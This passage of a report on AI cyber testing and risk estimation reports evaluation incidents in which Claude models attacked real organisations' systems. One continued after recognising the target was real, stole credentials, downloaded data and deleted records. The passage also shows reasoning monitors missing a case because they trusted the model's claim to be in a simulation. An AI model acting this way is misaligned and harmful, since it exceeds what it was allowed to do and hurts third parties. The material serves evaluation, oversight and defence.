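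Few people see the full results. Under Article 26, the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings, its repair plans and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation. Article 14 of the technical standards, reproduced in Springlex's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025), sets out what it must contain. The attestation confirms that the firm carried out the test as required, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it instead of ordering another test.

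An attestation certifies that a test followed the procedure, not that the firm is secure. A bank whose testers reached every target could receive the same attestation as one whose testers reached none. Mutual acceptance under DORA applies only among EU authorities, so it doesn't oblige the Bank of England to accept a TIBER-EU test, or an EU authority to accept a CBEST test.

This arrangement partly solves the problem of trust, because outsiders who can't see the result still know that a qualified authority has checked how the firm produced it. The arrangement depends on the authority having legal power over the firm and nothing to gain from a favourable result. The hospital could copy the method, but it may not have a regulator willing to oversee the test.

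### AI agents on live financial systems

No regulator or firm appears to have published an account of a CBEST or TIBER-EU test that used AI agents. Testers may be using them without saying so, since the test reports are secret, but the Bank of England says firms generally see putting AI directly into live networks as higher risk, particularly with safeguards off. It says they are exploring isolated environments and copies that resemble the live system. It also lists "human-executed attack simulation" separately from tests in such environments.

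An agent can act before a control group has time to meet. The TechRadar column argues that a shutdown plan is inadequate if cutting off the model requires several teams, a request to the supplier and an agreement about who is responsible. A bank would therefore need to rehearse the shutdown before giving an agent access to a live payment system.

Leaving AI out of these tests also has a drawback, because real attackers have begun to use it. Human testers may try fewer routes than a group of agents would, while agents on a staging copy can't test how the live security team responds. A firm could combine the two by letting agents look for routes on the copy, then asking human testers to try the most serious ones on the live system without warning the security team. This would test the live defences against routes that agents found, but not against an agent's speed.

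### Isolated tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had accidentally attacked live systems during cyber tests. Soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic had begun searching its own tests for runs in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. These six runs made up three incidents.

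All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks, and Irregular built the environments. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the error. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began. On 27 July it told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations, and it published its account on 30 July.

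In September, Anthropic disclosed that the search had missed some runs, including a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic found no other case of similar severity.

| Model | What it reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A machine belonging to an unrelated third party | Gained administrator access and saw one person's personal information |
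| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and reached a production database; continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package | Used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

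SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the attack by Opus 4.6, the oldest model, began after it accidentally made its assigned target unreachable. The model tried eight times to leave the task, but the test provided no way to do so, and it looked for another way to finish.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how one fictional target came to share a real company's name. Engineers at Irregular had invented a medium-sized firm for a scenario about a malicious employee. They normally check that such names are not already in use, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. Agents attacked the simulated firm in the vast majority of runs and targeted the real site in a handful.

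ComplexDiscovery reports that the same evaluator, Irregular, operated the environments behind disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Irregular attributes its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue and has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's own systems. AISI has also reported an incident in its testing of Mythos 5. An initial scan of METR's evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

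The incidents had little effect on the scores. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, far too few to change an average success rate noticeably. But a customer who believed the statement that the tests were isolated would have been wrong, and could not have discovered the error from the scores.

### Two companies' accounts, and one company's revisions

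In their published accounts, Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may be referring mainly to the incident with the shared name, or it may mean that all the scenarios had the same fault in their internet controls. Outsiders would need the setup records to find out which.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It said the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had written.

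Anthropic's researchers checked Mythos 5's stated belief by rerunning the model from points midway through the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The same method weakened Anthropic's reassuring observation in the July report that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself once it recognised a real target. In most of the later reruns that model continued its attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck. In July, Anthropic also said that in the Opus 4.7 incident the model had extracted credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In its September report, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

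Anthropic published these corrections itself, which is a reason to give its accounts some credit. But its investigators had the full transcripts in July and still drew conclusions they later revised. A reader with only their summary could not have spotted the problems.

### Records of how a test ran

Better records would help an organisation find out whether a fault affected its own test. A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated entry for every run, recording the test software version, the actual internet access, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and where the evidence is stored.

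The commentary also proposes two contract terms. The evaluator would have to tell customers about a serious fault in any shared system their tests had used, even if it found the fault during another customer's test. A customer could ask which of its past runs had used the faulty setup. Irregular already saves exact versions of its FrontierCyber targets, and the proposal would extend a similar practice to the software around them.

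A record of each run's internet setting can identify affected runs, but it can also be wrong. If the evaluator had recorded only the intended setting, the entries for these incidents would have listed access as off. The evaluator should also test the connection before each run. A program on the agent's machine could try to reach several outside addresses, and the run would start only if every attempt failed. This check could still miss an indirect route or a connection that opened later.

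Outsiders may also suspect that somebody altered the record afterwards, or ran the test 20 times and reported the best five. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, can rule out alteration because any change to the file almost certainly produces a different string. An evaluator could publish the hash of its test plan before starting, then show the plan to an auditor later. If the plan still produces the published hash, nobody has altered it.

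A plan that fixes the number of runs in advance also makes selective reporting harder. However, an evaluator could still do secret trial runs before publishing the hash, or publish a valid hash of a false record.

### Attested hardware

Attested hardware can provide evidence of which program ran. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change its contents. The processor calculates a hash of the program it loads there and signs the hash with a secret key unique to the chip. An outsider can check the signature using information the manufacturer publishes, then compare the hash with that of the expected program.

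Running a test inside a protected area could let an evaluator and a developer keep their secrets from each other. The evaluator would load its unpublished tasks, the developer would load its model, and only the score and a signed statement would leave the area. An outsider could then verify that a particular model had produced that score on a particular set of tasks.

The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the design. A valid signature is not evidence that the tasks were realistic, that the grader rejected shortcuts, or that the evaluator reported every run. For example, attested hardware would have certified the 151 readable flags in Milner and colleagues' study like any others.

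The method would be harder to use for a private scenario than for a set of puzzles. The hospital's agent moves between many servers, and the signature on one protected program doesn't cover what happens on the others. Even if the hospital put the whole staging copy inside attested hardware, an outsider would learn only that the copy hadn't changed during the test. Someone would still have to inspect the copy to check whether it matched the hospital's live systems.

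### Independent review

A reviewer can judge whether a copy is realistic and whether the conclusions follow from the logs if the organisation shares enough material. Two of METR's arrangements with Anthropic differ greatly in how much material Anthropic shares.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report about the risk of its models behaving harmfully. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions during publication. But the review can show only whether Anthropic's argument holds up as written, because the reviewers did not examine the evidence behind it.

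Anthropic agreed to give METR much wider access for the investigation of the four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

While gathering material for the second review, by METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. If it had handed over only the three incidents it already knew about, METR could have confirmed every detail without learning that a fourth existed. A reviewer therefore needs to see how the organisation selected the evidence as well as the evidence itself.

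Reading a random sample would not have helped much. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search contained a known incident. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them, and would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance.

Reviewers therefore depend on software to choose what they read, and the software can miss things too. Irregular notes that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary monitoring tools raise alarms about legitimate work. Anthropic tried new monitors that read the models' written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. Searching the logs for connections to outside addresses is cruder, but it doesn't rely on the model's claims.

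A reviewer may also depend on the company for access to its next model, which gives the reviewer a reason to be lenient. Readers can't measure that pressure, but they can take it into account if the review states who paid for it, what the reviewers saw and who could block publication. The hospital could ask an accredited testing firm to review its results and disclose the same details. The firm's report would be better evidence than the hospital's own, especially if the hospital agreed in advance to let the firm publish an unfavourable conclusion.

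### Publishing later

Delaying publication protects an organisation while it repairs its systems. Anthropic withheld most of the incident transcripts to protect the organisations that its models had attacked, but released a lightly redacted one from the Mythos 5 incident. Irregular waited to publish its account until its customers had commented on theirs.

Once a transcript is public, outsiders can check what the agent did and whether the company described it fairly, although one transcript doesn't show them whether the company chose a typical case. Before publication they have only a promise, which is more useful if it includes a date. The hospital could commit to publishing a redacted log 90 days after the test, or earlier if it finishes the repairs. An outside reviewer would decide whether to grant an extension.

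If a hospital publishes a private scenario after a delay, other people can rarely repeat the test. By then the hospital will have changed the live system, and a saved copy would contain code and network details that stay sensitive long after the hospital has fixed the flaw. The hospital could let a reviewer repeat the attack on the saved copy inside its own building, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewer.

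### Pooling results without names

Organisations can share what they have learned without identifying themselves if somebody they trust combines their results. According to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), the Bank set up a closed forum in July 2026 where the UK's most important financial institutions share their experience of using AI for cyber defence. Regulators, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part, and the Bank publishes only the main themes.

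The FCA, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published a similar summary in September. Firms told it that AI was finding vulnerabilities faster than they could respond, and that the value of AI depended more on the controls and expertise around the model than on the model itself. These are the firms' own reports, and the FCA doesn't say how many made each point. They are good evidence that several firms have had the same difficulty, but we can't tell from them how common it is.

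CBEST's pooled reports are based on actual attacks. Regulation Tomorrow describes one report that groups firms' weaknesses into five areas, including poor configuration and faulty access controls. A commentator in Professional Security cites 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST tests, or about 36 per test, and calls the tests "limited point in time assessments". The figure shows that the testers often succeeded at individual steps, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of tactics they tried. One very weak firm could also have raised the average.

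Pooling results also protects participants less when there are few of them. If four hospitals in a region took part, a remark about "a recently merged hospital" could identify one of them. Removing such details makes the report safer but less useful, because readers can no longer tell which results apply to organisations like theirs.

A pool would be more informative if its members ran the same few scenarios and the organiser published counts. The organiser might report that an agent with a nurse's account reached another ward's records in 5 of 13 hospitals. Each hospital could then compare its result with the others' without learning which others had failed. The organiser would have to fix the list of participants beforehand and check the logs, since otherwise a hospital with an embarrassing result could quietly drop out and make the group look safer.

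## From test results to an estimate of an organisation's risk

A count such as 5 of 13 hospitals gives a board or an insurer a starting point, but it leaves out how often anyone will attack and what a successful attack would cost. Lukošiūtė and Swanda made the same objection to capability scores in 2025, when there was little sign that AI had increased the number of attacks, and the attacks of 2026 test their argument.

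### Adoption and harm

Their framework combines a capability score with judgements about whether attackers will adopt the capability and how much harm would follow. That harm depends on who adopts the capability, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who could not before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied the framework to attackers who question an ordinary chat assistant. They wrote 100 technical questions in neutral language, each about a small part of an attack, and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models agreed to answer at least 90% of the questions and got between 33% and 55% right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, though the scores alone might look alarming, because the help made attackers somewhat faster but did not let them attack many more targets, and because a complete novice could do little with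 it.

Attackers soon moved from asking AI questions to using it to help carry out attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used a coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand payment. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

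According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, including automated attempts to find and exploit weaknesses in internet-facing systems. The NCSC said that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that the weaknesses were not new and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked.

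This is good evidence for the framework, which gives low cost and large scale as two of its reasons for adoption. A test of how well models write difficult exploits could easily have missed the change. But the NCSC's description has exceptions. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

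The moderate rating is out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected that this could happen and warned that automating the later stages of a ransomware attack would raise the risk considerably. They also discuss the objection that nobody can tell in advance which capabilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test widely and treat the scores as an early warning. They reply that researchers can't study everything and have to set priorities. Events in 2026 give the objection some support. AISI reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones in April, about five months before the rise the NCSC describes. But many of the autumn's attacks probably needed much less skill than completing that range did, so the timing may be a coincidence.

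Nobody has published a figure for the rise, and AI's part in a single attack is hard to establish. In November an attack disrupted the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, reports that Andy Burnham confirmed the use of AI but did not describe what it had done, while Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. The department took online services down as a precaution but kept paying pensions and benefits. The harm would have been far greater if payments had stopped, and the department could not have learned whether they would from any test of an AI model.

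### SaferAI's six steps

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify adoption and harm as well as capability. Murray works at SaferAI, which researches AI risk management, and Swanda is a co-author.

They first chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to the most capable states spying on governments. In one, moderately skilled criminals break into a small company through a public-facing application, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

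The second step was to divide each scenario into factors:

> yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

The first two factors multiply to give the number of attempts, so this is the three-term formula with its first term split in two. The chance of success is also a product, with one term for each step the attack requires, such as getting in or moving to another machine. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

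The third step was to estimate a baseline for each factor, assuming AI gives attackers no real help. The team used threat reports, case studies and other data, mostly from before attackers had widely adopted AI, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. These data are incomplete because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Sources also give very different values for the same statistic.

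Next, the team needed indicators, which are measurements of an AI model's capability. They considered about two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The team ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest task it can solve.

In the fifth step, experts estimated how each level of ability would change each factor. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and estimated again. The small-company ransomware scenario alone needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round, one for each of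 ten factors at five levels of ability.

Repeating that for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In the last step, aggregation, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Thousands of these draws would show how the uncertainty in each factor affects the total.

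### What the estimates showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than in the baseline. It was higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase with the late-2025 AI.

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell when attackers used AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. Because this second cause is a fault in the method, the fall is weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

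Both simulated and human experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts gave values up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total harm sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The harm estimates for the other eight scenarios, which had no human experts, could therefore be far too low.

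The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, hacking tests provide evidence mainly about probabilities, so better tests would not settle the experts' largest disagreements.

Murray and colleagues list their risk model's reliance on two benchmarks among its main limitations. Neither benchmark tests deception, yet the scenario with the largest estimated increase was phishing. That estimate relied on simulated experts inferring an AI model's skill at persuasion from its skill at hacking. The team also linked each factor to only one benchmark, although several abilities may affect a single factor.

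The simulated experts may also have underestimated the volume of attacks. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought that the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. The NCSC's account of fast, persistent and cheap attacks is a reason to doubt this. However, without counts of attackers and attempts, nobody can tell whether each attacker is trying more often or more people are attacking.

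The model also leaves out defenders' reactions and assumes that attackers have full access to an AI's abilities. Experts asked only for next year's total damage could allow for both, but if one said £1 billion and another £10 billion, nobody would know whether they disagreed about the number of attackers or the damage per attack. Murray and colleagues published detailed estimates so that critics could find such disagreements. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

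### Bayesian networks and thresholds

AI developers have tried to define the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further protection. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, from the University of California, Berkeley, criticises most of these thresholds for using vague words such as "meaningful" and for treating risk as either present or absent. A few are more precise. For example, the AI company Magic sets its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking into critical infrastructure.

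The Berkeley researchers propose estimating the probability of harm with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. New evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others.

Suppose the security officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the attackers interested in her company use AI agents. She expects a burst of fast, persistent probing in 60% of months if they do and in 15% if they don't. After a month with such a burst, the probability that they use agents rises to 50%, because a burst with agents (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12) was as likely as a burst without them (0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12). A Bayesian network would then update the estimated number of attempts and, from that, the expected loss.

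SaferAI's model is also a Bayesian network, but a simplified one. It calculates the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but it can't be used to calculate every effect that one step has on another. It also treats each step as a complete success or failure, so it can't represent an intruder who gets only half the data. The Berkeley researchers want networks that can also be used to infer the likely causes of an outcome and to find which change would most increase the risk. They illustrate the idea with phishing but don't offer a finished threshold.

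They also suggest ways to check a network, for example by giving it only the data from before an incident and seeing whether it would have predicted what happened. The autumn of 2026 is a good period to test. Researchers could enter the evidence available in August and see whether the network forecasts a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Even an accurate network would not establish how much risk is intolerable, which the Berkeley researchers call a societal question. It would also need constant maintenance, and some of its data would come from security companies that profit from alarming figures.

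### A worked estimate

A single organisation can start with something much simpler. The figures in the example below are invented, and each range is meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten. The officer splits the chance that an attack succeeds into the chance that the attacker gets in and the chance that they then reach valuable data.

| Input | Before the private scenario | After it |
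|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 (0.5 to 8) | Unchanged |
| Chance of getting in | 25% (12.5% to 50%) | Unchanged |
| Chance of reaching the data from there | 40% (10% to 75%) | 20% (6% to 39%) |
| Loss per success | £1.5 million (£0.3 million to £7.5 million) | Unchanged |
| Expected yearly loss | £300,000 (£25,000 to £3.6 million) | £150,000 (£13,000 to £1.7 million) |

The 40% is a figure for the whole sector. She might get it from pooled results like the hospitals', adjusted for what shared tests show about newer models. A public benchmark could show her that the figure is going out of date, but she could not get the figure itself from one.

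She then commissions a private scenario in which an agent with an employee's login tries to reach the data on a staging copy of her systems while her security team is on duty. It makes ten full attempts from randomly chosen starting points and succeeds once. She combines this result with the sector figure by counting the sector figure as five earlier attempts, two of them successful. That gives three successes in 15 attempts, or 20%. The Berkeley researchers describe a similar way of weighting expert opinion as if it were a small set of data.

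The weight is a matter of judgement. If she gave the sector figure as much weight as 50 attempts, the same test would lower her estimate only to 35%.

She learns nothing from the test about how many attackers will try, or how often they will get an employee's login. Her estimate of the loss could have changed if the agent had reached something she hadn't considered, but it reached only data she had already included.

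To combine the ranges, she treats each one as a factor f above and below the best guess. The number of attempts has an f of 4, for instance, because 8 is four times 2 and 0.5 is a quarter of it. If the inputs are independent, then roughly

> combined factor = exp √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

The uncertainty factors are 4 for attempts, 2 for getting in and 5 for the loss. The factor for reaching the data was about 2.9 before the test and about 2.6 after it. The test halved her best guess but hardly reduced her uncertainty, since the combined factor fell only from about 12 to about 11.

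For this company, the loss per success accounts for about 44% of the remaining uncertainty, the number of attempts for 33%, and the chance of reaching the data for only about 15%. Even a perfect test of that chance would leave a range of about £16,000 to £1.4 million. If she instead went through her contracts, backups and recovery plans and narrowed the loss per success to between £0.75 million and £3 million, the range would be narrower, at about £21,000 to £1.1 million.

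With different inputs, another term could contribute the most uncertainty. A company that knows its losses well but has never tested its network might learn most from a private scenario. In Murray and colleagues' model, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

If the number of serious attempts doubles next year, her best guess returns to £300,000, cancelling the reduction from the test. The inputs may not be independent, because AI that makes attacks more successful may also attract more attackers. High values would then tend to occur together, making the true range wider than the one she calculated.

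### Matching the test to the decision

Not every decision needs the whole formula.

| Decision | Most useful test | What the test can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | Unpublished shared tests, with safeguards on and off | How many attackers will use the model |
| What to fix first | A private scenario | Which routes attackers will choose |
| How much to spend on security | A private scenario, within a full estimate | Attempts and most of the loss |
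| What to charge for insurance | The same scenario at many clients | Losses that hit many clients at once |

The decision to release a model affects every organisation, so one company's private scenario is of little use in making it. Shared tests can measure how much more attackers could do with the new model than with the last one. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Berkeley researchers warn that comparing each model only with earlier ones can make growing danger look normal. If every release adds 10% to the risk, each increase looks small, but seven releases nearly double the risk. The developer should therefore also compare what attackers could do with the model to what they could do without AI.

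Testing with safeguards both on and off shows how much they reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the chance that an attacker gets full access. They left this factor out because determined attackers could get round most safeguards at the time.

The officer can often choose what to fix first without estimating the loss. If two routes lead to the same data and cost the same to repair, and attackers try them equally often, she should close the one where attacks succeed more often. In practice, attackers prefer some routes. The autumn's automated attacks targeted internet-facing systems, so she has good reason to start there. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC, while acknowledging that none of his advice was new, recommended that organisations remove internet access from services that don't need it, establish who owns each connected system,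 and take offline any old system that they can't scan, patch or monitor.

A budget does need the full estimate, and the officer should base it on the average of all the possible values, because her best guess leaves out the small chance of a very expensive year. Her best guess is £150,000 a year, but her range extends much further above that figure than below it. If each range follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, or nearly so, the average is about £380,000. Suppose a new control costs £100,000 a year and halves the chance of an attacker getting in. Using the average, the control would save about £190,000 a year and be worth buying. Using the best guess, it would save only £75,000 and look like a poor purchase.

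An insurer has more data on attempts and losses than any one client, and can spread chance losses across all of them. If it had 1,000 clients like the officer's company, each facing two serious attempts a year with a 5% chance of success per attempt, it would expect 100 successful attacks a year. If the attacks were independent, the total would be between 80 and 120 in most years. If a new AI model doubled the chance of success at every client, the insurer would face about 200 successful attacks in the same year. Testing each client separately with last year's model would not have revealed this increase.

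Private scenarios can still help the insurer tell stronger clients from weaker ones, as long as every client runs the same scenario and has to report the result. Otherwise, mostly clients that did well would report. The insurer also needs to know how likely it is that total losses will exceed its reserves, which the average loss doesn't show. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extreme losses poorly.

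### When to redo the estimate

In December 2026 the NCSC advised reviewing any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, Help Net Security reported, and that includes SaferAI's figures. In 2025, SaferAI's "current" AI solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Today's best models are probably much closer to the case SaferAI then treated as hypothetical. Organisations can reuse SaferAI's six steps, but they need new numbers.

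An old analysis may still be right about the direction of change. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC forecast that AI tools would very probably give a wider range of attackers the means to break into systems. A company that took this forecast seriously may have planned well, even if it could not predict the models of 2026.

It helps to date each input separately. An estimate of the number of attempts that dates from before September 2026 does not include the rise that the NCSC describes. The chance of success needs reviewing after a major repair, a change to the network or the release of a much stronger model. The loss per success can also go out of date. Murray and colleagues note that ransom payments and other costs can change greatly from one year to the next.

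A fixed yearly review could easily come too late. Even AISI misjudged how long the Zero Energy range would last. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Engadget. The officer should also decide now which events will prompt an early review. One should be the release of an open-weight model with Astra's abilities, which Haigh expects during 2027.
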